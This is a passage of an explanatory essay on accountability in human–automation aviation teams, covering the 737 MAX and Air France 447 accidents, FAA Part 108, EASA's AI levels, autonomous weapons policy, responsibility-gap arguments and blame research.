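The Malaysian case resembles Lion Air's. In both, a sensor was faulty, software acted on its data and the crew had no instructions for responding. The Malaysian crew were climbing through about 38,000 feet and had time to recover, while the Lion Air crew were only a few thousand feet above the sea and their automation kept restarting. The different outcomes alone therefore don't show that the Malaysian crew were better pilots.

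In January 2009, a US Airways Airbus lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that this gave the people aboard a better chance of survival than trying to reach an airport. An automated pilot could also calculate that no runway was within reach, but it could divert to the river only if its designers had allowed for landing on water.

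In the observers' data, only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it into the flight computer. On the others, the crew had to adapt, for example to a new clearance or bad weather. A design that replaces a pilot has to handle these everyday changes as well as the rare emergencies.

### Hindsight and missing flights

People who know how a flight ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was. The crew of Flight 447 heard a 54-second stall warning among other alarms, after losing the airspeed readings that would have helped them judge it. A reader who knows that the aircraft stalled may find it hard to believe that they didn't respond.

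A flight recorder can show which switch a pilot moved, but often not why. The working group says that investigators usually can't reconstruct intentions, decisions and the use of automation with much confidence. The official boards identified only two autopilot mode-selection errors in the 26 accidents, although pilots described several in voluntary reports. Either these errors rarely lead to accidents or investigators lack the data to find them.

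Comparing accidents with major incidents is a partial check on explanations that seem convincing after a crash.

| Problem that reviewers identified | 26 accidents | 20 major incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots were out of the control loop | 54% | 50% |
| Training was inadequate | 50% | 30% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% |
| Automation was too complex | 12% | 35% |

Pilots were out of the control loop, meaning unprepared to take over, about as often in the major incidents as in the accidents. Being out of the loop may make emergencies more likely, but it doesn't explain why some ended in an accident. Differences in other factors are suggestive but could be due to chance, because there were so few cases. Overconfidence, for example, appeared in seven accidents and three major incidents.

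Ordinary flights are an even better comparison. Crews failed to cross-check each other's actions or entries properly in almost 60 percent of the accidents, more than twice the share on ordinary flights. Suppose, for illustration, that these errors occur on 25 percent of all flights and in 60 percent of accidents, and that there are 10 accidents in 10 million flights.

| Flights | Number | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
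|---|---|---|---|
| With a cross-checking error | 2.5 million | 6 | 2.4 |
| Without one | 7.5 million | 4 | 0.53 |

The error is associated with about 4.5 times the risk of an accident, so training crews to avoid it is worthwhile. Yet only six of the 2.5 million flights with the error end in an accident. An investigator who sees only those six may think the error made an accident almost inevitable. The illustration also can't show that the error caused the extra risk, since a difficult flight may produce both errors and accidents.

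Abundant data on failures can also mislead people who plan new aircraft. The abstract of *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* cites analyses that implicate human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, and says people have used this figure to justify giving humans a much smaller role. But the figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent and any new ones that a machine would cause, so it doesn't show that removing pilots would eliminate 80 percent of accidents. Holbrook, a NASA researcher, calls failing to consider how humans contribute to safety a significant and largely unrecognised risk.

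Airlines could correct some of this imbalance by studying uneventful flights, as the observers did. But an air taxi may have no spare seat for an observer, and pilots may behave differently when someone is watching. An air taxi operator could instead compare recordings of routine flights with pilots' own accounts of what they noticed and prevented, but the pilots would have to trust the operator not to use the recordings against them.

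### From conventional automation to autonomous aircraft

MCAS and the autopilot on Flight 447 performed fixed functions. The Predator B could fly a route by itself, but people chose the route in advance. None of these accidents shows how a pilot would respond to an agent that finds its own solutions.

The lessons about handovers and displays probably still apply, because they depend on what the person knows and has time to do. An air-taxi pilot who suddenly receives control needs to know why, whether a simple rule or a neural network triggered the handover. A battery estimate based on one faulty sensor can cause errors in a sophisticated planner as well as in a simple alarm.

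Other remedies are harder to apply to a learning-based wingman. Boeing could have described MCAS in a few paragraphs, but nobody can list everything such a wingman might do. Investigators traced the nose-down commands on Flight 610 to one sensor and a written rule, and Boeing's engineers later changed the software to compare both sensors. After a wingman's bad turn, investigators might find no comparable rule. They would need a record of the data the wingman had received, the software version it was running and what it had shown the pilot.

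The Nogales investigators lacked some of the evidence they needed because nobody had recorded the conversations inside the control station or the phone calls made during the search for the drone. The NTSB asked the border agency to record both in future. At the agency's request, the NTSB withheld details of the drone's permission to fly. Secrecy is likely to be a greater obstacle to investigating accidents with uncrewed wingmen, since explaining why one failed could help an enemy defeat the others.

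## Who is accountable: rules, law and studies of blame

Accident investigators look for causes, while regulators, prosecutors and courts decide who is accountable. In the United States, those decisions usually begin with the pilot. Under the federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The pilot may break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

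The rule gives one person both a duty and the power to carry it out. Holding pilots responsible for a flight is fair if they can overrule anyone or anything that affects it, but less fair if they have that power only in law and a computer moves the controls.

### Where the rule strains

A person can be directly responsible for a flight without being solely responsible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an airline captain is responsible in flight for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft. But according to a 2026 Federal Register document, the dispatchers who plan airline flights from the ground hold joint responsibility with the captain. If both overlook a storm, neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

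Pilots can also defend themselves by showing that they relied on someone else. The NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, set out the conditions in a 1992 case, *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs*. The task must have been another person's responsibility, and the captain must have had no duty or means to check it and no reason to doubt that person's work.

Suppose the air taxi's computer overestimates the battery charge. If the NTSB extended this defence to machines, a pilot with no other gauge would have a good case, but a pilot who ignored a second gauge would not. Each added display therefore gives the pilot another way to catch an error, but the pilot can also be blamed for missing what it shows.

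A pilot can't meet a duty to intervene if the aircraft allows less time than a trained person needs. Boeing assumed that a 737 MAX pilot would react to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

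The rule applies to nobody if an autonomous aircraft carries only a photographer, who isn't trained to judge whether its flight path is safe. Lawmakers then have to assign the pilot's duties to someone else, such as a remote pilot or the company that runs the flight.

### From a pilot to a company

The FAA's rules for small drones, Part 107, still require a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible and has final authority. According to the eCFR, most of Part 91, which contains its own pilot-in-command rule, does not apply to these drones.

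Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would drop that role for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the proposal as a corporate responsibility model, in which duties fall on the organisation rather than on individuals. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists deliveries, farming and surveying among the permitted uses. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their load, but could not fly higher than 400 feet above the ground or carry people.

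Companies would need a permit for lower-risk operations and a certificate for higher-risk ones. The table compares a certified company's duties with the current rules for small drones.

| Question | Part 107, in force | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for safety? | Remote pilot in command | Operations supervisor |
| Who intervenes in a flight? | Remote pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
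| Does that person need an FAA pilot certificate? | Yes | No, in either position |
| Can one person fly several drones? | Only with a waiver | The FAA would decide case by case |

A good argument for this change is that blaming coordinators would give supervisors little reason to assign them fewer drones. If a supervisor assigns 20 drones to one coordinator and two of them need help at once, the coordinator can attend to only one. The supervisor could have hired more coordinators or flown fewer drones.

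The coordinator would still have a duty to intervene when necessary. The FAA received more than 3,000 comments, and DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports an objection that restricting people to high-level commands would remove human intervention as a backstop. For example, a coordinator who could only order a drone to land or return could not steer it around a child on the landing spot. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established safety roles.

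The FAA can suspend a careless pilot's certificate, but a coordinator would have no certificate to suspend, so the FAA would have to act mainly against the company. That might make individuals less careful, but it would also make it harder for a company to blame one employee and carry on as before.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the proposed rule would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. Exceptions would cover flights to and from airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. The FAA proposed this because drones can't easily detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but a pilot may not see a small drone against the ground in time to avoid it. The duty would fall on whoever could have installed a transmitter, even if they could do little in the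 last seconds before a collision.

This dispute has helped delay the rule. DroneXL (2026) reports that the government missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by an executive order. The FAA had reopened the public comment period in January to ask about right of way and position broadcasting. As of 3 December, according to Ryan, the White House had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and Congress had set a separate deadline of 7 December for the FAA to issue it. The proposal was not yet law, and the final version may divide these duties differently.

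### Human oversight in Europe

EASA classifies AI into four levels according to what the AI leaves the person to do. It described these levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or affecting decisions | Software sorts recordings of past flights |
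| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | The computer lists free landing pads and the pilot chooses |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The computer turns toward a pad and the pilot can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | The computer diverts an aircraft that nobody is supervising |

EASA's guidance divides level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the machine works toward the person's goal by performing tasks assigned in advance. In collaboration, the person and the machine work toward a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. Holding someone accountable for an accident is harder in collaboration, because the division of work at that moment may have existed for only a few seconds.

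EASA wants the person "in the loop" to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors. It also asks authorities to check whether that role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The air-taxi pilot could legally reject the diversion, but had to notice and judge it during a radio call. A manufacturer that called this human oversight would need evidence that pilots can do it.

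EASA has not settled who is accountable at level 3. One question it suggests to authorities is who remains responsible for a decision made by advanced automation, but it offers no general answer. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* lists accountability among aviation professionals' main worries. Their average acceptance of eight imagined uses of AI was 4.4 out of 7, and two thirds rejected at least one.

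European rulemaking was still incomplete in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported for AINonline that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists the first proposal but not the second. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. Companies can use these documents to prepare, but drafts are not legally binding.

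### Commanders and autonomous weapons

Uncrewed wingmen raise the same questions about decisions to kill. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

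The same wingman could fall into either category. It acts as a semi-autonomous weapon if a fighter pilot picks out a radar station and orders the wingman to destroy it, and as an autonomous one if the pilot orders it to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a valley.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by limiting the targets, the area and the time, without anyone having to approve every shot. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

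People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. To support that duty, the directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and activate or deactivate its functions. The weapon must also stop an engagement or request more input if it can't stay within the limits the commander and operator intended.

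These requirements identify people who can be asked to justify the weapon's use, but they don't guarantee that any of those people can be punished. Suppose a well-tested wingman kills someone after mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher because of an error that nobody foresaw. The officials followed the review process, and the commander set reasonable limits. A prosecutor might find that nobody acted with criminal intent or serious negligence.

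### A gap in responsibility, or a person to fill it

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control and foresee. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for misusing it, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't work as specified. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

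One objection is that people can be accountable for a risk without being able to predict the specific event. Suppose tests show that a wingman misidentifies one target in 10,000. A general who approves 50,000 engagements should expect about five mistakes, even though nobody knows which targets will be misidentified. The general can be asked why five were acceptable and what precautions could have reduced the number. Similarly, a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without knowing whom the dog would bite.

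The objection works better for known kinds of error than for unknown ones. It also does not remove the difference between owing compensation and deserving blame. The legal scholar John Danaher (2016) calls one result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot has done but there is no suitable person to punish. This gap could be dangerous if an angry public punished whoever was closest to the harm.

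In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her cases include Air France 447, whose pilots received control at short notice.

A later criminal case fits her description in part. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver may have been an easy target for blame, but she had also done something wrong. The NTSB found that she had been watching her phone, and an attentive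 driver could probably have braked in time.

Elish's idea applies only if a person receives more blame than their control warranted. The main difficulty is working out what an ordinary trained person could have done with the same information and time. An investigator has to do this because otherwise any operator could use the idea as an excuse.

### Who paid for the 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX accidents are a useful test of accountability because prosecutors, regulators, shareholders and families all took action. The four pilots died in the accidents, so they could not be tried or fined.

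| Party | What happened |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States |
| Boeing | Paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors |
| Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of the accidents | Paid $1 million to settle related charges |
| Mark Forkner, former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX | Faced six fraud charges; a judge dismissed two, and a jury acquitted him of the rest in 2022 |
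| Boeing's directors | Settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid |
| Xtra Aerospace, the shop that repaired Lion Air's sensor | Lost its FAA repair certificate in 2019 |

Boeing's $2.5 billion agreement with the Justice Department included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million. In 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea. A new agreement in 2025 required Boeing to spend about $1.1 billion on another fine, compensation and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the criminal case that November. He doubted that dismissal served the public interest but held that he lacked the power to refuse it.

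Matthias's argument doesn't explain why no individual was convicted. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn, so its makers could have predicted what it would do with a faulty sensor. But the knowledge was spread among engineers, test pilots, managers and the staff who dealt with the FAA. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It can create a responsibility gap in a large organisation even when no AI is involved.

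The evidence for a moral crumple zone is mixed. In April 2019, Muilenburg said that in some cases the crews had not completely followed Boeing's procedures, and some American politicians and writers questioned the foreign pilots' skill. But most of the legal penalties fell on Boeing. In 2021, the company admitted that an unsafe condition in the aircraft had caused the losses for which the Ethiopian Airlines victims' families were suing, so the families could receive compensation without proving that the pilots were blameless.

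Forkner resembles Elish's operator more closely than the pilots do. He was the only person to face criminal charges, and his lawyers called him a scapegoat. Prosecutors said he had deceived the FAA about MCAS and that this deception kept it out of the pilots' manual. He had influence over that information but had not designed the software or decided that it should use one sensor. The jury found that prosecutors had not proved fraud, but it did not decide who else should have answered for the design.

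Payment also did not give the families everything they wanted. When Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian accident, the families gave up claims for punitive damages. The later trials dealt only with how much Boeing owed, and no jury had to decide which executives knew about the danger. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded one family $28.45 million.

### How people divide blame

Few experiments on blame involve aircraft. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) used a simplified air traffic control game. Its 31 participants each worked with artificial partners that gave recommendations. The researchers varied whether a partner seemed human or machine-like and whether it ranked above, level with or below the participant. They also varied the task's difficulty and whether the vehicles carried people or supplies. After each round,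 participants divided the blame for failures.

People accepted more of the blame when the partner had a lower rank and seemed more human. The effect of rank is reasonable, since someone in charge has more power to prevent a mistake, but a partner's human-like appearance gives the participant no such power. The FAA worries that people who personify software will blame it, but these participants took more of the blame themselves. The study was small and used a game in which nobody could be hurt, so it can't show how a pilot would react to a real accident.

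For *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys in which people read about a human drone pilot, an AI agent or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at terrorists. A strike would endanger a child, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants, 72 percent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51 percent about the drone. Those who were comfortable held humans and machines to the same standard, and over 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead.

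They still blamed the human and the machines differently, depending on which decision each had made. The researchers think this is because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's choice. If so, describing a wingman's orders and limits in more detail might change how much people blame it for the same action.

Research on cars gives clearer evidence about shared control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a human and a machine shared the driving and a pedestrian died. If only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore be too lenient toward defective automated cars. The maker of a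 defective air taxi could benefit in the same way if the pilot had also made a mistake.

People blame machines more when they believe the machines act independently. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, 2021), participants read about failures by human–robot teams and divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. They gave a robot described as non-autonomous almost as little blame as the surroundings, but gave one described as autonomous almost as much as the human. A manufacturer that advertises an aircraft as autonomous might therefore attract more blame than one that calls the same software an assistant.

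Those participants did not have the option of blaming the robot's maker. Some may have blamed the robot to blame the company, and others may have meant that nobody was at fault. Experimenters could find out by adding the maker and the operator's employer to the list of options, then asking separately who should explain the accident, pay for it or be punished.

In 2025, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash in Florida between the driver and Tesla. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot when he reached down for his phone, and the car killed a woman. The jurors assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver, 33 percent to Tesla and none to the car itself. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The verdict shows that people can hold an inattentive operator mainly responsible and still penalise the maker heavily, though one case doesn't show how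 juries generally behave.

Operators' sense of control also matters, because people who don't feel responsible may check less. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. Participants estimated the time between an action and its result, which usually seems shorter to people who feel they caused the result. Their estimates indicated that their sense of control weakened as the automation did more. A law that makes the pilot fully responsible can't by itself restore that sense of control.

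### Where to place accountability

An accident in the air taxi illustrates the main proposals. The computer mistakes a maintenance cart for a painted marking and lands on it while the pilot is answering the controller. A passenger is injured.

Pritchett would keep responsibility for safety with the pilot. This gives passengers and controllers one person to deal with, and the pilot a strong reason to stay involved. It works well if the pilot could see the cart and had time to abort. If not, blaming the pilot would punish them for a design they could not change and would do little to prevent the next accident.

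Another approach is to match accountability to who has control at the time. Designers could remove the mismatch between authority and responsibility by giving the pilot more power or fewer duties. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the duties of the person in the driver's seat of an authorised car. It generally protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. When the car signals the person to take over, the protection lasts through a transition period.

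A similar rule for the air taxi would hold its maker or operator liable for the landing unless the computer had handed over control in time. Setting that time would be hard, because ten seconds might be enough for an alert pilot in cruise but far too short for a startled one near the ground. A company might also hand over control just before every difficult moment to pass on the liability, so courts would have to judge whether a handover was reasonable as well as whether it took place.

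Placing accountability on the organisation avoids some of these arguments. Part 108 would do this through the company's permit or certificate, and international airline law already does it for compensation. When a passenger is killed or injured in an accident, the Montreal Convention doesn't let the airline avoid paying damages up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international unit of account) by proving that it took care. The airline can avoid paying damages above that limit by proving that it was not negligent or that only someone else was at fault.

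Makers face a related form of liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. These rules would help the air-taxi passenger, who would struggle to find the error in a neural network. But a company can treat compensation as a business cost, so regulators also need the power to ground aircraft or demand changes.

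All these approaches depend on knowing who was in control. German law already requires highly automated cars to record the time and place of each change of control between driver and machine. An air taxi would also need to record what the computer proposed, what it displayed, when the pilot responded and which command took effect. According to the FAA, drone operators under Part 108 would record each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it. The summary of those records does not include what the software displayed to the staff or what they told it to do.

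Even a detailed record can be unfair to the pilot. A log might read "warning displayed, control accepted" when the pilot only pressed a button to silence an alarm. Companies could design such confirmations mainly to protect themselves. Investigators would need the cockpit recording and the display to judge whether the pilot had understood the warning before accepting control.

No-fault reporting is meant to reveal errors before they injure anyone. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. European law also protects people who report honest mistakes, but not in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation.

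The air-taxi pilot might use such a system to report that the computer had mistaken a cart for a marking the week before the accident, when the pilot aborted in time. The report could prevent the accident only if the maker received it and acted on it. No-fault reporting can coexist with accountability if the law protects people who report problems but still penalises organisations that ignore them.

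### Sharing accountability when one party is a machine

A machine can help cause an accident, and a court can count its error as a reason to hold its maker liable. It can also produce a log or a plausible explanation of its decision. But it has no money to lose and no licence it values, and it can't owe an injured passenger an apology. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for about 20 months, the grounding cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars but did not punish the aircraft.

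The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that year in *Of, for, and by the people* that people could use such a status to shield themselves from liability. If an air-taxi company could assign liability for its accidents to a computer with a small insurance fund, victims might receive less compensation, and the company would have less reason to improve the computer.

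The law treats companies as legal persons even though, like software agents, they can't go to prison. But a company has owners who can lose money and managers who can be questioned and replaced. A software agent would need such people to fund and correct it, so a court might as well deal with them directly.

Only the people and organisations behind a human–autonomy team can therefore share accountability for it. Suppose a court awards the passenger $10 million and assigns 10 percent of the fault to the pilot, 30 percent to the operator and 60 percent to the maker. If each pays only its own share, the maker owes $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the passenger can collect all $10 million from the maker, which must try to recover $4 million from the others. This protects the passenger if the operator goes bankrupt.

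The duty to explain doesn't divide this way. The pilot must explain why they didn't look at the pad, the operator why it scheduled a landing during maintenance, and the maker why the software confused a cart with paint. A full explanation from one doesn't reduce the others' duty to explain. Even if the computer had been 90 percent of the cause by some calculation, the pilot and the companies would still have to answer for everything they could have done differently.
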